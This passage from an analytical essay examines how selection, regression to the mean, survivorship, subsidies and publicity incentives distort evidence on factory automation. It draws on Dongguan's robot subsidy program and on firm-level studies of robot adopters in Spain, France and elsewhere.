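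Nucleus had its own reasons to want attention. Its press release, *Nucleus Evaluates the Real ROI from Siebel Reference Customers* (2002), described the returns as negative, whereas The Register wrote only that customers did not believe they were positive, which would include breaking even. About six months later, the firm published a similar report in which 12 of 21 SAP customers had no positive return, according to destinationCRM's *Nucleus Research Deemed Presumptuous*. Debunkings are also selected for publicity, since a report that most customers were fairly satisfied would have made a poor headline.

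*Do SAP Successes Outperform Themselves and Their Competitors?* used company accounts instead of interviews. It compared the performance of publicly traded US firms that SAP listed as "Customer Successes" in the three years before and after they installed SAP's business-management software. It also compared each firm with the average of its direct competitors. Inventory turnover (sales divided by inventory) improved on both comparisons among the 34 firms with usable data. Operating profit as a share of sales did not improve significantly on either comparison among the 36 firms with data. The success stories thus seem to have been accurate about a process the software managed directly, while the benefit to the whole company was too small or too variable to detect. The profit test was not very sensitive, because the researchers fitted lines to yearly averages for only six years.

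Research has a similar problem. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos found that behavioral "nudges" had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in published trials, but 1.4 points in the full records of two organizations that run such trials.

### Regression to the mean at 1,000 invented plants

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones, because the extreme ones were partly due to luck, which doesn't persist.

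Suppose 1,000 plants install robots, and each measures the change in its output per worker over the first quarter. The measured gains are normally distributed with a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 20 points, so about two thirds of the plants measure a change between −15 and 25 percent. Only the ten plants with the largest measured gains make the news.

In a normal distribution, the top 1 percent lie on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The ten plants therefore report an average gain of 5 + 2.67 × 20, or about 58 percent. Some of this gain is noise, such as an unusually easy batch of products, a bad quarter before the robots arrived, or a counting error. If noise accounts for half the variance, then on average half of each plant's distance from the mean is real, and the expected true gain of the ten plants is 5 + 0.5 × 53, or about 32 percent.

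| Share of variance that is noise | Reported gain, ten best plants | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 58% |
| A quarter | 58% | 45% |
| Half | 58% | 32% |
| Three quarters | 58% | 18% |

A forecaster should expect about 32 percent from these ten plants next year, but still 5 percent from a typical plant that installs the same robots. The ten plants are lucky, but they are also exceptionally good at using robots, so correcting for luck does not make them typical. With half the variance due to noise, about 36 percent of the 1,000 plants are truly worse off after automating.

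Selection into adoption adds to this problem. If these 1,000 plants would have gained 3 percent without robots, the robots' average effect is only about 2 percent. The newspapers' 58 percent could still be an accurate measurement of those ten plants in that quarter.

A forecaster can estimate how much of the variance in measured gains is noise from a second measurement of the same plants. If the two measurements have independent errors, the correlation between the measurements equals the share of variance that is real, so a correlation of 0.5 means that half is noise. Two measurements that use the same starting quarter don't have independent errors, because a bad starting quarter inflates both gains. If Changying's defect rate was high before it installed robots because that period was unusually bad, some of the later improvement would have happened without the robots.

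### Survivors and early announcements

Survivorship bias arises when failures drop out of the record before anyone measures the results. If the worst 100 of the 1,000 hypothetical plants close or scrap their robots, the average measured gain among the other 900 is nearly 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for all 1,000, even though no plant has improved.

Even good surveys are vulnerable to survivorship bias. In 2019, Deng and colleagues asked German plants about their robot use over the previous five years and found only two that had got rid of all their robots by 2018. But the survey could not include a plant that installed robots in 2015 and closed in 2017.

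McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that heavier use of AI in US manufacturing was associated with lower productivity at first and, among firms that survived, faster growth later. The initial loss was 1.3 percent of total factor productivity for each standard deviation of AI use, but about 44 percent when estimated with a method designed to account for selection into adoption. McElheran and colleagues don't regard the larger figure as typical, since it applies to plants on the margin of adopting. Still, the difference suggests that the firms best prepared for AI adopt it most readily, and that their results understate how badly adoption might go elsewhere.

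An early loss is also a reason to doubt early good news. Companies tend to announce automation when a plant opens, or before, as Changying's chairman did when only about a tenth of his planned robots were in place. At that point a company has a forecast or a few weeks of figures, and it may not yet know what repairs and retraining will cost. Siebel's marketing promised a positive return in under ten months, whereas the customers Nucleus interviewed had used the software for more than two years.

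Results from short periods are also noisier. If the invented plants reported after a year, averaging four quarters with independent errors, noise would fall from a half to a fifth of the variance. The ten best plants would then report an average gain of 47 percent against an expected true gain of 39 percent, so the reported average would be lower than the quarterly one and much closer to the truth. But the quarterly figure comes out nine months earlier, and a reporter who has already written about the plant has little reason to write about it again.

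### The first factory of its kind

Reporters may choose a factory because it was first rather than because it had the best results. The People's Daily presented Changying's workshop as the first unmanned factory in Dongguan, which would have been news even if the workshop had performed poorly. If a reporter chooses a factory only by its opening date, there is little regression to the mean, because opening first is unrelated to having a lucky quarter. In the invented example, a plant chosen this way would have an expected gain of 5 percent if early adopters were like the other plants.

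The first sites to adopt a program usually aren't representative of later ones. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott 2015) examines an Opower program that encouraged households to save energy. Electric and gas utilities tested it in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Predictions based on the first ten trials substantially overstated the savings at the next 101 sites, even though those ten had proper control groups and plenty of data. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also started with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save.

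A manufacturer has similar reasons to begin with its most suitable line, perhaps one that makes a standard part in large volumes. The first manufacturer to automate may well be the one with the most suitable product. But technology changes more in factories than in energy programs, so a first adopter can also do worse than its followers. GM's Detroit-Hamtramck plant made mistakes that later carmakers could avoid. Allcott's result is a good reason not to treat early sites as typical, but forecasters can't use it to calculate how much to discount early results from robots.

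Factories that automate early may be useful to forecasters even if they are atypical, because they can show where others will go. The share of German manufacturing plants with robots rose from 5.2 to 8.2 percent between 2014 and 2018, so others were following. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US plants were more likely to have robots if other plants in the same area and industry had them. Neighboring plants may be copying one another, though they may also be using the same local integrators, the specialist firms that install robots.

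But followers can take a very long time. By 2018, German manufacturers had been installing robots for more than five decades, and about three quarters of plants in the motor vehicle industry still had none. The number of robots in German manufacturing grew by 44 percent in the four years to 2018, but most of that growth came from plants that already had robots, and new adopters accounted for only 13 of the 44 percentage points. Outside manufacturing, where robots are newer, the number grew by 132 percent, and new adopters accounted for 114 of those points. So the argument that other firms will follow the leaders looks stronger for a technology that is just entering a sector, as AI is in many offices. In the US, AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones, but six months is too short to tell whether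 the smaller firms will follow.

Records on followers could show whether a leader's success predicts what similar plants will do. A researcher would list the plants that resembled the leader in the year before it automated, then count how many adopted within, say, five years, how much they gained, and how many later removed the machines. The leader's story was a good preview if most of these plants adopted and gained about as much as the leader, but a poor one if few adopted or the gains shrank with each new group. Tiedtke's method already estimates the effect separately for each year's adopters before averaging, so comparable estimates by year of adoption would be a good place to start. In Dongguan, a forecaster would learn far more from staffing and output records for 50 of the city's planned automation projects, picked at random and including any that companies abandoned, than from another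 visit to Changying.

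## Subsidies, official targets and press incentives

Dongguan's automation projects belonged to a subsidy program, usually called "Robot Replace Human" in English, that the city launched in August 2014. The municipal government's action plan, *东莞市推进企业“机器换人”行动计划（2014－2016 年）* (2014), set a target of 1,000 to 1,500 projects by 2016. It listed reducing staff first among the program's aims, ahead of efficiency, quality and safety. The city also wanted labor productivity at its larger industrial firms to rise from 80,000 yuan per worker in 2013 to at least 110,000. If output stayed constant, firms would have to cut 27 percent of their workers to reach 110,000 yuan per worker.

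Officials had ordinary economic reasons to want machines. Xinhua Silk Road reported that the city was short 200,000 workers and that its minimum wage had doubled between 2010 and 2015. According to China Daily (2015), the local economy grew about 7.6 percent in 2014, below a target of about 9 percent.

Huang Yu, a researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who did fieldwork in Dongguan, described the program in a seminar. *Can Robots Save Dongguan?* (Huang, 2017) reports that the city budgeted 200 million yuan a year and that applicants had to show how automation had helped them shrink their workforce and improve efficiency, quality and safety. Companies bought the equipment first, and the city refunded part of the cost after officials accepted the finished project. The city's published subsidy schedule gives the standard rates under the 2015 rules.

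| Equipment | Share of cost refunded | Maximum per project |
|---|---|---|
| Any make | 10% | 2 million yuan |
| Made in Dongguan | 15% | 3 million yuan |
| Robots made in Dongguan | 25% | 5 million yuan |

The higher maximums applied only if local products made up at least half of the project's cost. Companies that leased machines could claim back interest for up to two years. From 2017 the city paid refunds of up to 30 percent to companies it had picked for rapid growth.

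The figures for Guangdong province are much larger and harder to interpret. Shine, a Shanghai news site, reported that the provincial government would invest 943 billion yuan over three years to replace workers with robots, and that 1,950 companies would be using them by 2017. *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) also describes a provincial fund of about $150 billion. Divided among the 1,950 companies, 943 billion yuan would be 484 million each, whereas the average project in Dongguan in 2015 cost 8 million. The 943 billion was probably a target for all investment in industrial upgrading, most of it private.

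### Why managers bought robots, or didn't

In late 2015 Huang and a colleague, Naubahar Sharif, interviewed staff at eight Dongguan factories that used robots and at four robot suppliers. They report in *Upgrading the Workshop of the World* that the city had subsidized half of the factories. But in *Industrial automation in China's "Workshop of the world"* (2019), they concluded that subsidies played only a minor role in the firms' decisions. Managers bought machines mainly because competition pushed them to cut their workforce, raise productivity and improve quality, and because some of the work was dangerous.

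A dozen companies is a small sample, and managers may prefer not to credit the government. But the program's totals support the same conclusion. Song and Shen report in *The Current Situation, Problems and Path Selection of “Machine Replacing People”* that companies declared 881 projects worth 7 billion yuan in 2015. The fund's annual budget was 2.9 percent of that, so it couldn't have refunded 10 percent to everyone. Companies spent only 18 percent of the money on equipment made in Dongguan. On the rest, they passed up at least 5 extra percentage points of subsidy, presumably because they thought other machines were better or nobody in Dongguan made what they needed.

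Staff turnover was another reason to automate. According to Huang's essay *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?*, robots at a bicycle helmet factory reduced the training time for cutting ventilation holes from six months to three days. Shorter training helps a manager a lot when workers often leave.

Small companies that held back had trouble raising several million yuan at once. Song and Shen point out that these companies often lacked collateral for a loan and that new equipment could be obsolete in two or three years. A refund after completion does little for a company that can't finance the purchase. Skills were also scarce. Only one of the eight factories trained its own workers for the machines, and its owner told Huang that anybody could buy machinery but someone had to design a good production process.

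### How subsidies change the evidence

The helmet maker spent 4.5 million yuan on its upgrade and went from 93 workers to 36. If each worker cost it 50,000 yuan a year, employing 57 fewer would save 2.85 million yuan a year. That annual cost is about 2,500 hours at the $3.30 an hour that Cheng and colleagues cite for Chinese manufacturing in 2015. The table also shows a less suitable factory, where the same equipment would replace only 42 workers and save 2.1 million yuan a year.

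| Subsidy | Cost to the company | Payback, 57 workers replaced | Payback, 42 workers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 million yuan | 19 months | 26 months |
| 10% | 4.05 million yuan | 17 months | 23 months |
| 25% | 3.38 million yuan | 14 months | 19 months |

This leaves out upkeep and assumes that output didn't fall. Sharif and Huang report that productivity doubled. If they mean output per worker, 36 people were making 23 percent fewer helmets than 93 had, and part of the saving came from that drop in output.

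If managers want their money back within two years, the helmet maker buys the machines even without a subsidy, while the less suitable factory buys them only with one. At this price, a 10 percent refund changes the decision only for factories where the machines would replace 41 to 44 workers, and a 25 percent refund only where they would replace 34 to 44. Subsidies therefore bring in marginal projects that wouldn't otherwise pay for themselves. This inflates counts of adopters more than it creates spectacular stories, because a project with spectacular results would usually have paid for itself without a subsidy.

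The requirement to show a smaller workforce is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on reported job cuts. It gave applicants a reason to count every job that a machine might replace, including vacancies they had never filled and workers they had moved to other tasks. Subsidy rules in Foshan, another city in Guangdong, instead gave companies a reason to add robots or overstate how many they had. According to the Japanese bank MUFG (2019), a company there could win 8 million yuan as a model robot user if it had at least 20 robots, or five on one line, and met investment and sales thresholds.

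Even so, Dongguan's applicants as a group reported much less expected displacement than the famous Changying case would suggest. They expected their 881 projects to replace 46,600 workers, or about 53 each. At that rate, 1,500 projects would replace 79,000 workers, less than a tenth of the number IEEE Spectrum reached by scaling up from Changying. The applicants also planned to spend about 150,000 yuan per worker replaced, compared with 79,000 yuan at the helmet maker. At 50,000 yuan a year per worker, labor savings alone would take three years to pay back the average project, about twice as long as for the helmet maker's project, which the researchers chose to describe.

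A subsidy also changes what a company's cost figures mean. With a 25 percent refund, the helmet maker could accurately report a payback of 14 months, though taxpayers had covered 1.1 million yuan of the cost. A forecaster who applied that figure to a place without subsidies would predict adoption too early. A refund of a share *s* of the price shortens payback by as much as a wage increase of *s*/(1 − *s*), so a 25 percent refund has the same effect as a one-third increase in wages. Forecasters can easily correct for a subsidy if the company discloses it, but success stories seldom mention one.

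### Evaluations of Chinese robot subsidies

Cheng and colleagues used the China Employer-Employee Survey, which is representative of the country's manufacturing sector, to study which firms adopted robots. Firms whose work required more manual tasks were more likely to adopt them, and several market and government factors were also associated with adoption. These correlations don't isolate the effect of subsidies, because a company with good government connections may get cheaper loans or bigger orders as well as more subsidies. Cheng and colleagues knew of no systematic data on the subsidies themselves.

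Ma (2024), in *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, searched the text of local regulations and found 244 municipal policies from 2014 to 2023 that subsidized robot buyers, at an average rate of about 17.5 percent. Around 43 percent of these policies paid only for locally made robots. Ma compared cities that introduced subsidies with weighted combinations of cities that didn't, choosing the weights so that both had followed similar paths beforehand.

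After a subsidy began, revenue at large industrial firms rose 7.8 percent and their employment rose 5.8 percent, but the number of new manufacturing firms fell by about 14 percent. A forecaster who read only about the large firms would conclude that robots create jobs, and would miss the jobs lost because fewer firms opened. Ma had no direct count of robots in each city, so he inferred their use from robot patents and new robot makers, both of which increased. In his economic model, a 20 percent subsidy raises total output by 1.2 percent and lowers total factor productivity by 2.4 percent, largely because firms with easy access to credit automate too much relative to the rest. These results depend on the model's assumptions about credit, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of cities.

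Branstetter, Li and Ren (2023), in *Picking Winners? Government Subsidies and Firm Productivity in China*, studied subsidies of all kinds to listed companies. The money tended to go to less productive firms, and grants for upgrading equipment did not raise productivity growth. Subsidies were, however, associated with higher employment in the same year. Together with Ma's results, this makes it risky to treat a subsidized company's growing workforce as evidence about automation, since the subsidy may have paid for some of the jobs.

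*Industrial policy and technology linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) reports that Branstetter and colleagues learned from managers and consultants that Chinese firms often hire people to help them navigate subsidy programs. In Dongguan, many accounting firms acted as application agents, and Song and Shen warned that some agents might falsify documents. Proven fraud is easier to find in electric vehicles than in robots. In September 2016, China's finance ministry named five bus makers that had improperly claimed about 1 billion yuan in subsidies, partly for vehicles that did not exist.

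### Smart factories and humanoid robots

China has since shifted its subsidies from replacing workers to making whole factories "smart". Since 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has sorted smart factories into four grades: basic, advanced, excellent and leading. In spring 2025 it counted more than 30,000 basic factories, 1,200 advanced and 230 excellent. It reported that the excellent ones had raised production efficiency by 22.3 percent on average and halved their defect rates. That gain is much smaller than the 162.5 percent that Changying claimed, even though the ministry had selected these factories for being unusually good, but efficiency may not mean output per worker here.

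A grade can bring a firm subsidies. Under rules from 2023, Dongguan offered up to 10 million yuan for a smart factory and 5 million for a smart workshop, according to ijiwei, a Chinese technology news site. Under a national pilot that began in 2025, Dongguan refunds up to 20 percent of a project's approved cost, with a limit of 10 million yuan. That limit is five times the standard one in 2015.

A country's progress towards a national target for robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, can depend heavily on which workers are counted. China's density reached 392 in 2022, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Ma, and the government was aiming for 500 by 2025. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a density of 166 for 2024, although Chinese factories installed another 295,000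 robots that year. The older figure implies only about 38 million manufacturing workers, while Cheng and colleagues put the number at 103 million in 2016. Most of the apparent fall must come from counting more workers, so whether China came close to its target depends on which workers are included.

Officials are now promoting humanoid robots. In Guangzhou, the Tianhe District government's *New policies fuel embodied intelligence robot industry with 300+ million yuan* (2026) describes annual support for AI-driven robots, mostly for research and testing. The city's Baiyun District offers grants of up to 10 million yuan to companies that complete specified robotics projects, according to its government's *Baiyun district earmarks 10m yuan for robotics sector* (2026).

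Humanoid robots don't yet pay for themselves in ordinary factory work. *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from the German China-research institute MERICS, gives their average price as 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. It cites a brokerage's estimate that the price would have to be 160,000 yuan, the cost of one worker for two years. Some local governments subsidize up to 30 percent of the cost of innovative automation projects. If a robot purchase qualified for the full 30 percent, a company that bought one for 300,000 yuan would still need 2.6 years to recover its money, even if the robot matched a worker's output, and more than five years if it produced half as much. A humanoid working in a Guangzhou factory in 2026 is therefore not evidence that it costs less than a worker.

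### Who gains from a striking number

Town governments in Dongguan had to report their projects, and the city used the results as an important reference when it assessed each town's industrial investment, so local officials had a direct interest in the numbers. The action plan put the Communist Party's propaganda department in charge of publicizing companies that had cut staff and raised efficiency, with help from the city's newspaper group and broadcaster. The city had thus called for such stories almost a year before the People's Daily reported on Changying. According to Huang's essay, the "workerless factory" that became famous in 2015 had received a city subsidy.

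But officials also had to reassure workers. Vice mayor He Yu told China Daily (2016) that only about 20 percent of manufacturers that automated had laid anyone off. A People's Daily article that Cheng and colleagues translate reported 71,000 fewer jobs at the 1,262 companies that had applied for subsidies by the end of 2015. It also quoted He as saying that more than 75 percent of companies in the program had kept or enlarged their workforce. Both figures can be true if the 71,000 are jobs on automated lines and the 75 percent refers to whole companies. An official can use the first figure to show progress toward the target and the second to deny that robots cause unemployment.

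State media followed the official line as it changed. Huang describes how they were first enthusiastic about workerless factories, then turned to stories about robots creating jobs after other reports had raised the prospect of mass unemployment. A forecaster who relied on such coverage would probably have overestimated displacement in 2015 and underestimated it a few years later. Cheng and colleagues counted 346 reports on industrial robots in the People's Daily over ten years. These mentioned a robot or technological revolution 206 times and job replacement or unemployment 85 times. Even the reports that mentioned lost jobs were generally positive.

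Plans could also be reported as achievements. *Guangdong's boomtown Dongguan gets technological upgrade* (Qiu, March 2016) relayed an interviewee's claim that a local precision mold plant had replaced nearly 2,000 workers with 1,000 robotic arms. These numbers almost exactly match those in Changying's plan of May 2015. If the plant is Changying's, the interviewee described the plan as if it had already been carried out.

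Robot makers gain from both the subsidy and the publicity. Ye Baohua, who ran Dongguan's economy and information technology bureau, told China Daily (2015) that official encouragement to buy local would "first and foremost" benefit the city's own equipment industry. Subsidies supplied 40 percent of the 2016 net profits of four listed Chinese robot companies, according to a report that Cheng and colleagues cite. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that buyers have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases to get subsidies, and that start-ups have reason to inflate their sales, but they don't estimate how often either happens. MERICS notes that humanoid robots in promotional videos seldom act on their own. Usually, engineers have programmed the movements in advance or a person is controlling the robot remotely.

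Companies seeking investors' money have the best-documented motive to exaggerate, because US regulators have brought cases. Nate, the shopping app, had raised more than $40 million. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Three months later it charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, partly through false claims about its technology. The consequences have ranged from criminal charges for Nate's founder to no civil penalty for Presto. These cases show that some companies make false claims, but not how many do, since regulators investigate only a few companies, often after the business has failed.

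A news site probably attracts more readers with a headline about robots replacing 90 percent of a factory's workers than with one about a polishing workshop. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) analyzed thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by about 2.3 percent. Upworthy is an unusual site, and this doesn't prove that an editor chose the Dongguan headlines for clicks.

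### Real machines behind the publicity

A motive to exaggerate makes a report less informative, because the report might well have appeared even if the results had been ordinary, but it doesn't make the claim false. Four of the factories in Huang's fieldwork had employment figures from before and after automation, and all four had cut the workforce on their production lines by 67 to 85 percent. Huang was critical of the program and had no reason to exaggerate its results. Compared with her figures, a 90 percent cut on one polishing line looks high but not absurd.

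The national totals are real too, even if some buyers and sellers inflate them. China installed more industrial robots in 2024 than the rest of the world combined. Subsidies helped, but Grant-Chapman and colleagues consider commercial factors, such as cheap components and huge production volumes, even more important. *China's smaller manufacturers look to catch the automation wave* (The Jakarta Post, 2025) reports that by late 2025 smaller factories were automating step by step. In a workshop in Jiangsu, a robotic arm moved half-built delivery vehicles while workers calibrated the cameras.

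Subsidy programs also produce useful records. Dongguan paid only after officials had accepted a finished project, so its files should show which machines a company bought and what it paid. The files are weaker evidence about jobs, because applicants supplied the job figures while seeking the subsidy.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight than the usual publicity. According to MERICS, the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker of humanoid robots, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans", though he had a commercial reason to give a higher number.

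## What firm data show about robot adopters and their competitors

Statistical agencies and customs offices collect data on firms regardless of publicity. Economists in Europe and Canada have used these data to find firms that bought robots and track their employment for years afterwards. In most of their studies, adopters later employed more people than similar firms did. Economists disagree about whether the robots caused this growth. Those who looked at competitors usually found that the competitors lost jobs.

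### How researchers find and compare adopters

Some researchers use surveys that ask manufacturers whether they use robots. The Spanish survey records only yes or no, so a firm with one robot counts the same as a firm with 500. Others use customs records, which give the date and value of each import. These records omit robots bought from domestic makers, and they can include resellers that don't use the robots themselves. They also omit many small buyers. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo explain in the online appendix to *Competing with Robots* that French firms had to itemize purchases from the rest of the European Union only if they bought at least 460,000 euros' worth of equipment and intermediate goods there in a year, which is roughly the price of four or five robots.

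Most of the studies then use a method called difference-in-differences. If employment rises 15 percent at adopters and 5 percent at similar firms without robots, the estimated effect of adoption is 10 percentage points. Similar firms are hard to find because adopters tend to be larger even before they adopt robots, as in Germany.

One remedy is to estimate each firm's probability of adopting robots from its size, recent growth, productivity and exports, and then reweight the sample. An adopter with probability *p* gets a weight of 1/*p*, and a non-adopter gets 1/(1 − *p*). A firm without robots that looked 80 percent likely to buy them counts five times, while one that looked 10 percent likely counts about 1.1 times. After reweighting, the two groups should be similar in everything the researchers measured. They can still differ in things the researchers didn't measure, such as whether a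 firm has just won a big order.

### Spain, 1990 to 2016

*Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) uses a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers. The share of firms with robots rose from 8 percent in 1990 to more than 20 percent in 2014, when firms with robots employed almost half of the workers in the sample. The paper's adoption analysis covers 4,446 firms that had no robots when they entered the survey, 646 of which later started using them. About 30 percent of these adopters later stopped using robots, which companies seldom announce.

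Size was the best predictor of adoption. Firms in the top quarter by output were 15 percentage points more likely to adopt robots than firms in the bottom quarter, even after adjusting for other characteristics. Exporters were about 6 points more likely to adopt than non-exporters with similar productivity, but the difference shrank to about 3.5 points when Koch and colleagues compared firms with similar output. Firms with a larger share of university graduates were less likely to adopt.

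Adopters' output rose by almost 25 percent relative to similar firms, and their employment rose by about 10 percent. Employment of workers without a five-year degree also rose. Labor costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of output, while the average wage did not change detectably. Koch and colleagues describe these as effects within four years, but the survey asked about robots only every four years, so some firms may have had robots for up to seven years.

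These estimates are much smaller than the raw differences between the two groups. Among firms that stayed in the survey throughout, those that had adopted robots by 1998 grew their workforce by over 50 percent between 1998 and 2016, while those that never adopted robots lost more than 20 percent of their jobs.

The adjustment may still be incomplete. Koch and colleagues checked whether firms that would adopt robots four years later were already growing unusually fast. Without adjustment, future adopters' output was about 7 percent higher than expected, a statistically significant difference. With reweighting, it was still about 7 percent higher, but the estimate was less precise and no longer significant. They took the loss of significance as a sign that they had modeled adoption reasonably well. But reweighting hardly changed the size of the early lead, so a good part of the later growth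 could have begun before the robots arrived.

Firms without robots did worse as robots spread through their industry. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to one half, employment at non-adopters fell by about 10 percent, their output fell by 17 to 20 percent, and they became more likely to close. In the same estimates, employment at robot users rose by between zero and 5 percent. If each group had half of an industry's workers, the industry would have 3 to 5 percent fewer jobs than it would without robots.

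Robot users' share of sales is an awkward measure for this purpose because it rises whenever these firms win customers, whatever the reason. Koch and colleagues got similar results when they used the share of firms with robots instead. But when they used the International Federation of Robotics' count of robots in each industry, the job losses at non-adopters were too small to distinguish from zero, and the evidence of lost output was stronger.

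The productivity results changed considerably between drafts. In 2019, Koch and colleagues estimated that total factor productivity in their sample had tripled since 1990 and would only have doubled without robots. In a revision, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) found small productivity gains from robots, and only at exporters. They also found that productivity had declined for much of the period, mostly because of firms without robots. The 10 percent rise in adopters' employment did not change.

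### Business stealing in an invented industry

Suppose an industry has 10,000 workers. One firm with 1,000 workers installs robots, cuts its prices and wins customers, and its employment grows by 10 percent. Its rivals, which have 9,000 workers between them, lose 2 percent of their jobs.

| | Jobs before | Change | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 1,000 | +100 (10%) | 1,100 |
| Rivals | 9,000 | −180 (2%) | 8,820 |
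| Industry | 10,000 | −80 (0.8%) | 9,920 |

The adopter can truthfully announce that it automated and created 100 jobs. Each rival's loss may be too small for anyone to notice, and the rival's managers may not know that another firm's robots caused it. Because the rivals together are nine times as large as the adopter, they need to lose only 1.1 percent of their jobs to cancel out its gain.

Business stealing also distorts difference-in-differences estimates. Comparing the adopter with its rivals gives an effect of 12 percentage points, because the calculation adds the rivals' 2 percent loss to the adopter's 10 percent gain. Even if the adopter had not hired anyone, the estimate would be a gain of 2 points. So a forecaster can't learn how many jobs robots added from a study that compares adopters with their own competitors, even if the two groups were identical beforehand.

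A national forecast depends on where the rivals' jobs are. If half were abroad, the home country would lose 90 jobs at rivals and gain 100 at the adopter, for a net gain of 10. The industry worldwide would still lose 80 jobs.

### France, 2010 to 2015

The best-known study of both robot adopters and their competitors is *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020). It used customs records, robot suppliers' customer lists, a government survey and tax files to identify the 598 of 55,390 French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These adopters were 1 percent of the firms but had 20 percent of manufacturing employment. They included 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers.

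Over the five years, adopters' value added (sales minus purchased inputs) grew about 20 percent more than that of firms of similar initial size and productivity in the same industry and area. Total hours worked grew 10.9 percent more. Labor's share of value added fell by 4.3 percentage points, and production workers' share of employment fell by 1.6 points. When Acemoglu and colleagues weighted firms by their hours, so that large firms counted for more, the relative gain in hours was 5.4 percent. The weighted figure is more useful for forecasting total employment.

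To estimate the effect on competitors, Acemoglu and colleagues measured each firm's exposure to robot adopters, meaning how much its markets overlapped with theirs. A firm that makes half its sales in a market where adopters have 40 percent of sales, and half in one where they have 10 percent, has an exposure of 25 percent. They compared firms with the same main industry but different mixes of products. For every additional 10 percentage points of exposure, a firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

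They then combined both effects for a 20-percentage-point rise in adoption, the increase that occurred in their sample. For every 10,000 workers in an industry, adopters' own growth added 70 jobs and competition from adopters removed 390, for a net loss of 320 jobs, or 3.2 percent. The loss drops to about 1.2 percent when they use broader industry categories. The calculation excludes jobs that cheaper products might create in other industries.

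Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that firms with better growth prospects may be more likely to buy robots. If so, their estimate of how robots affect the firms that adopt them is too favorable. The same problem could affect the estimate for competitors. If customers switch to a firm because they prefer its new product, that firm may expand and buy robots while its rivals cut jobs that they would have cut even if nobody had automated.

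### Denmark, Canada, the Netherlands and Portugal

Around the time Danish firms adopted robots, their sales rose by an average of 20 percent and their total wage bills by 8 percent, according to a lecture handout by Heckman (2023) on the work of the economist Anders Humlum. Wage bills therefore fell by about 10 percent relative to sales. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2021) reports that adopters laid off production workers and hired engineers, researchers and technicians. Production workers therefore lost jobs at these firms even though total wage bills rose on average.

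Jay Dixon, Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu used robot imports to identify Canadian firms that had adopted robots. They found that employment rose at these firms, although the number of managers fell.

James Bessen and colleagues followed individual workers in the Netherlands instead of firms' headcounts. After a firm spent unusually heavily on outside automation services in a year, its existing workers were more likely to leave, and on average they lost about a tenth of a year's earnings over the next five years. The firm's total employment could still have risen if it hired other people, so headcount is a poor measure of what happened to the people who worked there when it automated.

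Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) report that the number of robots per 10,000 Dutch industrial workers rose from 68 in 2014 to 209 in 2020. They found more hours worked at firms that adopted robots and losses at competitors. Workers whose tasks robots could do lost earnings and employment, while other workers gained. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen also warn that adopters are often on a different growth path from other firms.

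The contrast between small and large firms in Portugal may explain why some studies find gains and others losses. Tiedtke found an average increase of 9 percent in total hours over the five years after a firm's largest purchase. By the fifth year, hours were up about 19 percent at firms with fewer than 50 employees and down by a quarter or more at larger ones. Studies that count every firm equally mostly reflect small firms, while those that weight firms by employment mostly reflect large ones. Tiedtke notes that Bisio and colleagues (2025) found the same split in Italy.

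France doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because weighting reduced the gain in hours but left it positive. The results also differ on which workers benefit. In Portugal, hours grew most for less educated and blue-collar workers, and large firms cut the hours of scientists and engineers most sharply. That is nearly the reverse of the Danish result. One reason may be that robots were a very small part of what the Portuguese firms bought.

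### The demand-shock problem

*Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) poses the most serious challenge to the finding that robots create jobs at the firms that adopt them. It argues that a rise in demand for a firm's products (a demand shock) leads the firm to both hire people and buy robots. Employment and robots then increase together even if the robots themselves eliminate jobs.

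The Spanish averages illustrate the difficulty. A firm with 100 workers might adopt robots, raise its output by 25 percent and expand to 110 workers. If the robots lowered its costs and the lower costs brought in all the new orders, the robots created 10 jobs. But if the orders would have come anyway, the firm would have needed 125 workers to fill them without robots, so the robots eliminated 15 jobs. The firm's output, headcount and robot purchases are the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from those figures alone what caused the extra sales.

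Bonfiglioli and colleagues set out the problem in a model. In it, a firm's employment rises with automation only if

(σ − 1) × ln(*w*/*r*) > 1/(1 − κ)

Here σ is the percentage by which sales volume rises when the price falls by 1 percent, *w*/*r* is the cost of labor relative to machines, and κ is the share of tasks that machines already do. If σ is 4 and labor costs 1.5 times as much as machines, the left side is 1.22. At a firm that has automated 10 percent of its tasks, the right side is 1.11, so a little more automation adds jobs. At a firm that has automated 40 percent, the right side is 1.67, so more automation removes jobs. If labor costs barely more than machines, the left side is close to zero and automation always removes jobs, as with the so-so technologies that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

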